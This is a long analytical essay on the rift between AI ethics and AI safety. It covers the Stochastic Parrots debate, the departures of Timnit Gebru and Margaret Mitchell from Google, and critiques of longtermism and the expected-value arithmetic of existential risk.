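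In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku works internally. They prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal pattern representing Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced it with the pattern for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". When writing rhymes, the model chose candidate rhyming words before starting the line. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it said its method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Claude had also learned from more than raw text, so the result doesn't refute Bender and Koller. But "haphazardly stitching" is a poor description of a model that uses a representation of Texas to reach the answer "Austin".

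In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, and the contest's graders gave it a gold-medal score. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, Bender told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball. Taken literally, this is false, because chance can't explain five correct Olympiad solutions. She may mean that the system doesn't aim at the truth, so it produces right and wrong answers in the same way. That is a more serious point, and it matters to anyone who relies on a chatbot for medical advice.

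In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) narrows the claim. She describes the phrase as a name for a mistake in reasoning, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that fluent models are intelligent. She also distinguishes language models from whole AI systems, which she doesn't count as parrots. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a critique on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, objects that this is a new justification for an old phrase. The objection is about half right. The 2021 passage is largely about readers who see intentions where there are none, but it also includes a claim about what the machine does, which Mitchell's version omits. Pointing out the mistake also leaves open whether models are intelligent, since a bad inference can have a true conclusion.

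Bender has conceded much less. Shortly before publishing *The AI Con* (2025) with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she debated whether chatbots understand with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 (Computer History Museum, *Parrots vs. Sparks*). She repeated in El País (*Emily Bender y Alex Hanna*, 2026) that models only manipulate form. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, which would make it confused to ask how intelligent AI has become.

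### Why the paper divided the two groups

Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that the belief that a model understands is a source of harm. They did not discuss extinction. Readers who think a person wrote a generated text will trust it, although no one is accountable for whether it is true. Their examples include extremists filling a recruitment forum with invented supporters, and a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Facebook's translator was not one of the very large models, so the case shows the danger of fluent mistakes in general. They thought the belief also wastes research effort, because scientists chase test scores that don't measure understanding. They concluded that work on imitating people was "a bright line in ethical AI development".

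Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, extend this argument to vocabulary. They argue that words such as "reasoning" and "hallucinating" encourage misplaced trust, and that describing the system as the one acting hides the people who built it. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who advised in 1976 that a researcher tempted to label part of a program "UNDERSTAND" should call it "G0034" and see whether anyone is still impressed.

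Safety researchers who follow Bostrom focus on what a system can do. They saw models improve at one task after another as developers made them larger, and they expected this to continue. Whether a system understands in Bender and Koller's sense matters little to them. A chess program beats every human player without communicative intent, and a machine that plans well and has the wrong goal would be dangerous without it too. So a safety researcher could accept the octopus argument in full and be just as worried about extinction.

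The two views conflict because each makes the other's language look dangerous. If describing a model as a capable mind does harm, then so do warnings about superintelligence, even sincere ones. If capabilities are growing quickly, calling the models parrots encourages people to relax at the wrong time.

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna go further than the 2021 paper. They describe AI as a con that enriches certain people, and argue that the systems are not intelligent, make more mistakes than companies admit, depend on thousands of remote workers, and give no reason to expect an apocalypse. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender said that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia tell the same story, since both present all-powerful machines as inevitable and imminent.

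The octopus argument cannot support that last step. The inference from "these systems do not understand" to "these systems will not be dangerous" assumes that only something with communicative intent could do large-scale damage, which Bender and Koller never argued. The case in *The AI Con* has to rest on other grounds, such as the systems' mistakes and the motives of the people selling them.

The two groups agreed more about what developers should do than about what models are. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to document their data, imagine how a project might fail before starting it, and consider the costs before making models larger. They also asked whether developers could watermark generated text to make it detectable, and whether policy could regulate its use. A safety researcher could support all of this, and the Future of Life Institute later cited the paper in its pause letter.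 But the reasons differed. Bender and colleagues wanted money and talent to go to other kinds of language technology, while many safety researchers wanted time to learn how to control the systems they expected to arrive anyway.

Some people on the AI safety side had seen the paper before it came out. The acknowledgements thank Jack Clark, a former OpenAI policy director who later co-founded Anthropic; Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI; and Iason Gabriel, a DeepMind philosopher who writes about value alignment, for comments and discussion.

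## The departure of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell from Google

Readers at OpenAI and DeepMind commented on the draft of *Stochastic Parrots*, but Google, which employed five of the paper's seven authors, ordered it withdrawn. Within three months Google had lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team, first Gebru and then Mitchell.

In the emails and memos that became public, researchers argued with their managers about who decides what a company's scientists may publish. Gebru later became one of the best-known critics of effective altruism, which can make the dispute look, in hindsight, like the time when AI ethics broke with AI safety.

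### From approval to an order to withdraw

Mitchell had started the Ethical AI team and persuaded Gebru to join as its co-leader in September 2018. The team had about a dozen members, including engineers and social scientists, according to *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry*, a CNN story republished by KVIA. Gebru described her time there as a constant battle. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that when she wanted to become a manager, people at Google asked whether she knew she could lose her job over it. None of the other new managers she spoke to had been asked that.

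In September 2020 Gebru, who was trying to get Google to consider the ethics of large language models, sent Bender a private message on Twitter asking whether she had written anything on the subject. Bender had not, but she suggested a joint paper and sent an outline within two days. A month later they submitted the paper to FAccT.

Gebru submitted the draft to Google's internal review on 7 October, and Google approved it a day later, according to Vice. The authors also sent it to more than 30 researchers. Gebru said she wanted comments from people who built large language models, used them or worked on bias in them, and from people likely to disagree with the paper. Bender expected the paper to "ruffle some feathers".

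On Thursday 19 November, by Gebru's account, a meeting appeared in her calendar about two and a half hours before it began. At the meeting, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering at Google Research, told her to retract the paper by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru asked who objected and to what. Google eventually offered to have her manager read feedback to her from a "privileged and confidential" document, but did not tell her who had written it. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply and sent it on the Friday, in the hope that Google was open to "further conversation rather than just further orders". On Monday 30 November Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or taken the authors' names off it. Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020) explained that Google objected to its own name and those of its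 employees appearing on the paper, so Bender could still have published it.

Most of these details come from Gebru, and Google declined to comment on her interview. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, later confirmed that Google had approved the paper, that reviewers had then decided it fell short, and that Gebru had demanded to know who the reviewers were.

### The first three days of December

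Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google explained how it had reached the decision, including whom it had consulted and exactly what they had said. Her other condition was that Dean and another executive hold meetings about the treatment of researchers. If Google refused, she would work out a date for leaving that disrupted her team as little as possible.

On 1 December 2020, Gebru emailed an internal mailing list called Google Brain Women and Allies. The subject line was "Silencing Marginalized Voices in Every Way Possible", according to Insurance Journal's *AI Ethics Scholar's Exit Adds to Google's Employment Practices Woes* (2020). Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains the full text, much of which is about hiring. Gebru wrote that women made up about 14% of the organisation's hires that year, and that her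 own manager, Samy Bengio, had reached 39% without any incentive from Google. She told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for acting on them, and to look for ways to put pressure on the company from outside. She described the order to retract her paper but did not mention the paper's subject.

On Wednesday 2 December 2020, Google told Gebru that it was accepting her resignation and cut off her corporate account. She was on vacation and learned this from people who reported to her. According to Platformer, the company also found her email to an internal list "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". That evening she tweeted that Jeff Dean had fired her.

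Dean wrote to staff on Thursday that reviewers had been given one day when Google required two weeks, and that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said it omitted newer research on making models more efficient and reducing their bias. By his account, Gebru then threatened to leave unless Google met her conditions, and the company respected "her decision to resign". He also regretted that she had told hundreds of people to stop work on diversity programmes. This loosely paraphrased her message, which told them to stop writing documents and to hold the leadership accountable.

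### Whether Google fired her

Gebru and Google agree that she wrote she would leave if the company refused her conditions. Google treated this as a resignation, but Gebru told NPR that she "obviously didn't" resign. Platformer did not publish the email with the conditions, so accounts of its wording come from people who disagree about what it meant. Alabama Public Radio reported that she had offered to talk to her manager about "a last date".

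Dean's own account strongly suggests that Google fired Gebru. He wrote that she would "leave Google and work on an end date", which implies that nobody had yet chosen the date. Google then chose that same Wednesday without her. The complaint about her email to the list also fits badly with a resignation, because an employer doesn't need to find fault with someone's conduct to accept one. According to Vice, Bengio knew nothing of any resignation. Gebru offered to leave on certain terms, but Google ended her job on different ones. Most people would call that a firing, although her ultimatum gave the company the opportunity.

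Whether Gebru was legally fired is less clear. Vice wrote that California law treats workers as fired if they give a leaving date and their employer ends the job immediately. Gebru had not given a date, so the rule as Vice describes it doesn't quite cover her.

In a memo to all staff on 9 December, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised because "Dr. Gebru's departure" had led some employees to question their place at the company, and promised a review. He did not describe it as a firing or a resignation, as CBS News noted in *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar*. Gebru read the memo as an apology for how things had played out, not for what Google had done to her.

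### The argument over the review

On Monday 7 December, Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of employee activists, published a rebuttal from members of the Ethical AI team. They had found in the records of Google's internal reviews that most approvals came just before a conference deadline and 41% came after it. Gebru cited the team's analysis of 140 recent papers, which found that most had been submitted and approved within a day. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal who was not an author, tweeted that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review.

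The figures come from Gebru's colleagues, but together with Le Roux's remark they make it hard to believe that Google normally enforced the two-week rule. They don't show why Google enforced it this time.

Dean's scientific complaint was stronger on carbon emissions than on the draft's treatment of existing research. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, the draft had 128 references and mentioned work on smaller models and on measuring bias, but argued that this work was not enough. Dean was right that the main carbon figure was misleading, as the correction he co-signed in April 2021 showed. But retracting the whole paper was a strange remedy, because Google could have given its five employees who worked on it the unpublished details behind that correction in October or November, and they could have changed the number.

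One possible explanation is that Google had a financial interest in language models. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, noted that Google used its language model BERT in search and earned money by renting out the computers on which other companies trained such models. Another is a procedure for "sensitive topics", which employees told Dave and Dastin that Google had introduced in June 2020. Under it, Google asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before they worked on subjects such as face analysis or categorising people by race. Gebru said she did not know what had set off the events and doubted that they were only about the paper.

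### The petition

Google Walkout also hosted an open letter of protest. Its signatories asked Dean and the others involved to explain the decision to the Ethical AI team and the public, and asked Google Research to commit itself to academic freedom. Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*, gave a total of more than 1,400 signatures on the morning of 4 December, nearly 600 of them from Google. TechTarget gave the exact split between Google staff and others. MIT Technology Review's article of the same date gave more than 1,400 from Google staff alone, plus 1,900 others. The counts probably differ because MIT Technology Review, which updated its article on 7 December, counted later.

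| Date | Google employees | Others | Total | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2020, morning | 591 | 823 | 1,414 | TechTarget |
| 4 December, probably later | over 1,400 | 1,900 | about 3,300 | MIT Technology Review |
| Around 8 December | 2,040 | 2,658 | 4,698 | Vice |
| 9 December | over 2,200 | about 3,100 | over 5,300 | Kahn |
| 15 December | over 2,600 | 4,300 | about 6,900 | MIT Technology Review |
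| Second week of March 2021 | nearly 2,700 | over 4,300 | about 7,000 | KVIA |

Nearly everyone who signed did so within two weeks. On 16 December Alex Hanna, a member of the Ethical AI team, sent Pichai the team's own demands. Fortune (2020) reported that the team wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior job and wanted Dean and Kacholia to apologise to her. The team also wrote that AI ethics research must be able to contest "the company's short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas".

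### Mitchell's firing

In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its systems. A source told Axios that she had been searching company correspondence for evidence of discrimination against Gebru (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). She was also criticising Google in public. After Pichai met the leaders of historically Black colleges, she tweeted that the company could repair the damage it did to Black women or "try to find more Black people to like you".

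Google fired Mitchell on 19 February, five weeks after the lockout. A spokesperson said a review had found several violations of the code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said most of this was news to her, according to KTVZ's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team*. She told CNN she had "no doubt" that Google had fired her for her advocacy on race and gender and her support for Gebru.

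These explanations are compatible. Mitchell may have broken rules on handling files, and she may have done so only because of what had happened to Gebru. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google would have fired another manager for the same thing, because they don't know what was in the files or how the company had treated earlier cases. Unlike with Gebru, Google did not dispute that it had fired Mitchell.

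Google fired Mitchell on Friday 19 February 2021, the same day that Jeff Dean apologised to staff for the handling of Gebru's exit and announced that the inquiry into it was over. Google did not release the findings. Research executives told a staff meeting that day that they were working to regain trust, according to Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021).

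### New rules, departures and a new institute

On 18 February, Google put ten teams, including Ethical AI, under Marian Croak, a Black vice president. Grant and Bass (2021) reported that she had already moderated a meeting between Dean, Kacholia and Black employees a few days after Gebru's dismissal. Google also tied executives' pay to diversity goals and had human resources staff review sensitive departures. In its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, Google wrote that the new exit procedure and a more consistent research review came "after a prominent researcher left".

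Researchers outside the Ethical AI team also had reason to worry about Google's research review. On 8 February Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, had sent an internal email showing how the company's lawyers had altered a technical security paper he co-wrote on extracting training data from language models, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Google said it had only corrected misused legal terms. Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review was confusing and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify it before July.

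Bengio resigned, and by May 2021 Apple had hired him, according to a Reuters story listed on NDTV's *Margaret Mitchell* page. Gebru thought he had protected her team for two years and had got into trouble for it.

The AI ethics community also distanced itself from Google. FAccT suspended the company's sponsorship in early March, as the conference was presenting *Stochastic Parrots*. Google had sponsored every meeting since the first in 2018. Gebru had co-founded the conference, but its co-chair said she took no part in the decision. Google Walkout asked universities to refuse Google's money until the company committed to research standards that outsiders could enforce. Bender said anything Google published now had "a big asterisk next to it".

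In December 2021, a year after she lost her job, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with money from charitable foundations. She wanted it to study AI from the perspective of the people and places most likely to suffer its harms. In her 2020 interview she had already said that researchers needed more choices than the Pentagon's research agency and corporations. She gave a more personal reason in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2022) in March. She expected large technology companies to blacklist her and thought it would be very difficult to work at any that didn't.

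### Ethics, safety and the events at Google

In an interview with MIT Technology Review twelve days after losing her job, Gebru blamed vice presidents who she said did not respect her team, and a racist and sexist culture that she thought companies shared with universities. She did not mention AI safety, effective altruism or extinction. Her supporters also blamed the company. Meredith Whittaker of AI Now told Vice that Google had a financial interest in continuing to use large language models and would have had to make structural changes if it had listened to Gebru.

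The reaction among AI safety researchers is harder to establish. Newspapers divided the petition's signers into Google employees and everyone else, so the totals don't show how many worked on safety. The BBC reported that DeepMind researchers had signed, according to Mind Matters' *Google's Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020). DeepMind employed safety researchers, but also many people who worked on games or biology. Even a full list of names would prove little, since someone could support Gebru without signing, or sign to defend academic freedom without agreeing with her about language models. The petition therefore doesn't show whether safety researchers abandoned her or rallied to her.

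In 2020 the two groups disagreed more about the models than about the firing. Kahn observed that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 discussed some of the same problems as *Stochastic Parrots*, including bias and energy use, and won a best-paper award that December. He suggested that OpenAI still behaved like a start-up, while a corporation of Google's size may dislike paying people to criticise its technology. But OpenAI's researchers described the problems while building a much larger model, whereas *Stochastic Parrots* asked developers to consider not building one. Dario Amodei, lead author on *Concrete Problems*, was the last author on the GPT-3 paper. So at least one prominent safety researcher was making the kind of system that Gebru wanted companies to reconsider building, and he would have been doing so even if Google had not objected to her paper.

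The timing also counts against the idea that the firing caused the split. In 2016, four years before the firing, Crawford attacked the attention given to superintelligence. Gebru published her essay against effective altruism's influence on AI safety in late 2022, almost two years after she left Google. When she talked to the Associated Press that March, she expected technology companies to shut her out.

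The events at Google probably affected the dispute indirectly. They made *Stochastic Parrots* famous and led Gebru to found an institute where no employer could tell her to take her name off a paper. They also gave AI ethics researchers a strong reason to distrust research funded by technology companies. Some of the best-known AI safety work came from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, so that distrust could easily extend to that work too.

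The same events could also have given the two groups a reason to cooperate. Gebru asked for legal protection for whistleblowers, labour protection for company researchers, and outside oversight. A safety researcher who found that an employer's new model was dangerous would need all of these. Stix and Maas did not include whistleblower protection among their four areas, although it fits their method at least as well as disinformation does.

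## The critique of longtermism and effective altruism, 2021 to 2022

In December 2020 Gebru blamed Google for the loss of her job, and two years later she blamed effective altruism for the direction of AI research as a whole. In between, criticism of longtermism reached general magazines. Three of the people who developed it, Émile Torres, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, had worked in existential-risk research, not AI ethics. Much of their criticism concerned a short calculation.

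### The arithmetic

The best-known version is by Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a 2013 article. Bostrom supposed that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people at a time could live on it sustainably. If a life lasts about a century, then

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Now suppose somebody could cut the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², so a millionth of one is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in a hundred million. The expected gain is the number of lives at stake times the change in probability:

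10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

A reduction in risk too small for anyone to measure is therefore worth as much, on average, as saving a hundred million people.

Bostrom then estimated that at least 10⁵² lives might one day be lived as computer simulations, and gave that estimate a 1% chance of being right. On those figures, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10³⁰ lives. He gave the answer as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is ten billion times too low. The error doesn't affect his argument, which is perhaps a reason to be uneasy about numbers of this size.

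Longtermists find the argument compelling because each step is familiar. People multiply the size of a harm by its probability when deciding how high to build a flood wall. Most people also think it would be wrong to bury waste that will poison somebody in 500 years, so they accept that distance in time doesn't make a person matter less. Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war, but that the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the deaths of the last 1% would also end all the history that might have followed.

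Critics can object to the argument at several points. Bostrom assumed, for simplicity, that the value of lives adds up and that it doesn't matter whether a person already exists or might be brought into existence. Some philosophers instead hold a "person-affecting" view, on which an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for somebody. On this view, extinction is terrible for those who die in it, but the 10¹⁶ possible future lives don't count as a loss because there is nobody for whom never being born is worse.

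Another weak point is the 10¹⁶ figure itself. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks longtermists have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. His *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* starts with cumulative risk, since humanity has to survive every later century as well as this one. If the risk of extinction stays at 1% per century, humanity lasts another 100 centuries on average. At a billion lives per century, that makes 10¹¹ lives, and the same tiny cut in this century's risk is worth about 1,000 lives instead of a hundred million. Bostrom called estimates of 10% to 20% for this century fairly typical, and if that level persisted, the figure would be about 100 lives or fewer. Bostrom's result therefore requires the danger to fall to almost nothing and stay there. Parfit did think the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous period, but that is a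 forecast, which Bostrom's calculation does not establish.

Other critics worried more about how people would use the calculation than about the calculation itself. If an unmeasurably small reduction in extinction risk is worth more than a hundred million lives, almost any ordinary charity compares badly. Bostrom wrote that altruism is too scarce to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". He also wrote that there are clearly other moral ends, and that his principle of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe was a rule of thumb. Even as a rule of thumb, it could redirect a donor's money.

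### Why AI came out on top

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill used the calculation to compare causes. They took insecticide-treated bednets as roughly the best way to help people now. Nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Greaves and MacAskill then estimated what $100 would do for the far future, using three guesses about how many people are still to come.

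| $100 spent on | 10²⁴ future lives (main estimate) | 10¹⁸ (low) | 10¹⁴ (restricted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, counting near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, which assumes no space settlement or conscious computers, only spending on AI safety does more good per dollar than bednets. The AI estimate also has the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. They conceded that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on how cost-effective AI safety work is. Critics who asked what longtermism meant in practice would soon have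 come to AI.

AI scenarios also help longtermists answer the person-affecting objection. In their scenarios, a superintelligent machine, or a dictator who controls one, may rule over a very large population for a very long time. Those people would exist either way, so preventing the bad outcome would improve lives rather than add them.

Greaves and MacAskill are more open about where their argument might fail than their critics sometimes allow. One worry is what philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but somebody who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing. They regard this as one of the most plausible objections to their argument. They reply that theories that avoid fanaticism also have strange implications,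 and that society's chance of averting an AI catastrophe by spending $1 billion, which they put at one in 100,000 or more, isn't tiny. But at the same odds per dollar, a single donor giving $10,000 has about a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference, and they admit that their argument is less clear in that case.

Greaves and MacAskill argue for strong longtermism on the grounds that far-future benefits are many times larger than present ones, not that present ones are small. They apply the argument to a graduate choosing between AI safety research and development economics, and conclude that AI safety is better in expectation. Critics were right to treat this as a recommendation to spend one's working life on something other than present poverty.

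### Torres's two essays

Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, had spent some months as a visitor at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In 2021 they attacked the field in two magazine essays, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in Current Affairs and *Against longtermism* in Aeon. In Aeon they described themself as a former longtermist who had published a book defending the general idea four years earlier, and called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

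The July essay in Current Affairs begins with climate change. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who also helped to found the Cambridge centre, had said that climate change would not be an existential risk without runaway warming. Torres attributes this view to a focus on the next billion years, over which warming that kills millions but leaves civilisation able to recover matters little. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute, had estimated the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from superintelligent machines. Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of the world wars and the Black Death as "mere ripples" from the viewpoint of humankind as a whole.

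Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other very slightly raises the chance that 10¹⁴ unborn people will come to exist. On their restricted estimate, raising that chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth exactly a million lives, so they would have to toss a coin. This follows from the total utilitarian assumptions they adopted at that stage of the paper, and many readers will find it a good reason to reject those assumptions.

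Torres's most damaging quotation comes from Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. By Torres's account, Beckstead later oversaw tens of millions of dollars in funding for Bostrom's institute. Torres quotes the passage accurately, omitting only its four opening words, "To take another example". Beckstead argues that saving a life has effects that spread through an economy and compound for generations, and that these effects may be larger in rich countries because their workers are more productive and they innovate more. He concludes that it now seems more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal.

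Beckstead qualified this in three ways. He had said earlier that by "important" he meant only good consequences for the world in general, leaving aside justice and special obligations. "Other things being equal" also leaves out cost, and saving a life usually costs far more in a rich country than in a poor one. And he said that he didn't have great confidence in his thesis as a whole. Torres's paraphrase, that we should "care more about" people in rich countries, therefore goes too far. But the objection remains, because Beckstead did rank lives by their economic effects. Torres complained that some countries are poor partly because of colonialism, which is the kind of consideration Beckstead had set aside.

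Other quotations are less reliable. In *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Avital Balwit points out that Torres quotes Bostrom as giving existential risk the first four places on the list of priorities, but leaves out the start of the sentence, which limits the claim to standard utilitarians. Torres also quotes Greaves and MacAskill as saying that effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years act as "little more than tie-breakers". The June 2021 version of their paper doesn't contain that sentence, although it still recommends looking first at only the far future to identify the best options.

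Balwit also thought that Torres missed the variety of longtermist views but sometimes touched on real problems. Haydn Belfield had conceded more in *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, which answered an earlier short book by Torres. Belfield wrote that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but that newer versions of longtermism by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill avoid them.

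Torres replied to Balwit line by line in *A Harmful Idea*, and noted that Balwit had worked at Bostrom's institute. Torres objected to the benign-sounding slogan that future people have moral worth. Most readers take it to mean that somebody alive in 2300 matters as much as somebody alive today, and Torres agrees with that. But the versions of longtermism Torres was attacking hold that the death of a living person is no worse than the failure of a possible person to be born. Torres is right that these are different claims, and that Bostrom's calculation depends mostly on the second.

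Torres also feared that the philosophy could excuse atrocities, because it is hard to say what would be too much to do for 10⁵⁸ future people. Torres cites a similar warning from Häggström, who leans towards the safety side, about what political leaders might do if they took Bostrom's argument to heart. Torres goes further, writing that the right thing in Bostrom's example is "obviously to sacrifice billions" of people. But Bostrom was comparing two benefits, and he didn't discuss killing anyone.

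Greaves and MacAskill answer the worry in a footnote about the guillotine, where they say that prohibitions on such serious wrongs are absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good. This is a reasonable reply about killing. But the prohibition is not part of the calculation, so it protects people only if whoever does the calculation also accepts it, and it does not protect people whom a donor decides not to help.

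### Criticism from inside the field

In December 2021 the criticism came from two people who still worked in the field, Cremer at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) calls the study of global catastrophes vital but argues that existing approaches to it are not yet fit for purpose and may even increase the danger.

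Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach". In the 2024 version, they say it defines existential risk in terms of the loss of a very large amount of future value, which depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions. (Transhumanists want to use technology to change human beings fundamentally.) Under Bostrom's definition, for example, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it survived for a billion years but never reached its technological potential. Someone content with that future doesn't have to see it as a disaster, and Cremer and Kemp think most people don't share the values that make it one. They find it undemocratic for a small group to speak for humanity on this basis, especially when its views suit elites who are helping to cause the risks.

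Cremer and Kemp propose more modest remedies than Torres does, and researchers could accept them all while continuing to study pandemics or AI accidents. The two want research on how humanity might die out to be separate from the ethical questions of whether that would be bad and what kind of society would be best. They also want a more diverse field, better methods of risk assessment and more democratic policy recommendations.

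Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post whose title presented it as a case of how effective altruism deals with its critics. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish. Senior scholars had told them privately that people who criticised central figures could lose their funding, though she and Kemp didn't know whether this fear was justified. Torres had already reported that three colleagues had withdrawn from joint work under pressure from longtermists. Outsiders can't easily check these accounts, but Cremer and Kemp had far milder views than Torres and more to lose, which makes a chilling effect fairly believable. Google's researchers had made a similar complaint a year earlier, though about their employer rather than a donor.

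### Gebru's essay in Wired

Gebru (2022) brought this criticism into the argument about AI in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. WIRED published the essay on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT and a few weeks after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading effective altruist donor. The essay makes several claims that need to be assessed separately.

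She first describes effective altruism as an alarmingly influential movement that is overwhelmingly white and male and based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley. Crawford made the same complaint in 2016 without naming a movement, and neither complaint can show that the danger is unreal.

She then claims that the movement is driving the research agenda in AI. This is plausible for AI safety but looks too strong for AI as a whole, at least if the influence came through grants. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021 that only one major foundation, Open Philanthropy, had AI risk as a key focus, that it spent under $30 million a year on the problem, and that the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were small.

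Gebru's most serious claim is that this influence has produced "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. Her main example is OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others backed in 2015 to build AGI that would benefit humanity. The claim has some support, since OpenAI's safety-minded researchers, including Dario Amodei, built GPT-3, and larger models followed. It is harder to show that the race would not have happened without them, because Google was building very large models for its own commercial reasons. Many people in AI safety also thought that building AGI quickly was reckless, so Gebru was attributing to the movement a strategy that its members disagreed about.

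*Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of AI Safety* ends by offering Te Hiku Media as an alternative. This Māori organisation built language technology to revive te reo Māori and licensed its data so that the benefits go to Māori first. Gebru contrasts it with Stability AI, which she says took artists' work from the web without consent. The contrast illustrates well what she wanted AI to be, but it is weaker as evidence about AI safety, since Stability AI was known for releasing an image generator and not for worrying about extinction. She attributes both the feared "AGI apocalypse" and the promised "techno-utopia" to the same privileged group, which is how Torres had described longtermists the year before. Gebru later approached Torres about writing a paper, as she recalled in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, and the acronym TESCREAL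 came out of that work.

Not everyone in effective altruism returned the hostility. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the movement's forum, called Gebru and Mitchell's dismissal unfair and described their side as natural allies. Its author wanted the two to have as much support as possible, and knew that Gebru had tweeted about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit".

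### If the danger is near

Gebru, Torres, Cremer and Kemp all treated concern about extinction as part of a philosophy. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone within their lifetime can object without any philosophy of the far future. Ord spends sixty pages arguing that the death of everyone would be bad, and a reviewer on the blog Slate Star Codex wondered whether anybody disagreed. A later critic of Torres wrote in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that effective altruists are often persuaded to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

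Greaves and MacAskill's figures can be used to compare AI safety with bednets while counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and $1 billion spent on AI safety removes one hundredth of that chance, the money saves 80,000 lives on average. That is 0.008 lives per $100, about a third of what bednets achieve. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the bottom of the range that Greaves and MacAskill attribute to experts, the figure rises to 0.08, about three times what bednets achieve. At 5%, the median answer from AI researchers in a survey they cite, it is 0.4, or sixteen times the figure for bednets.

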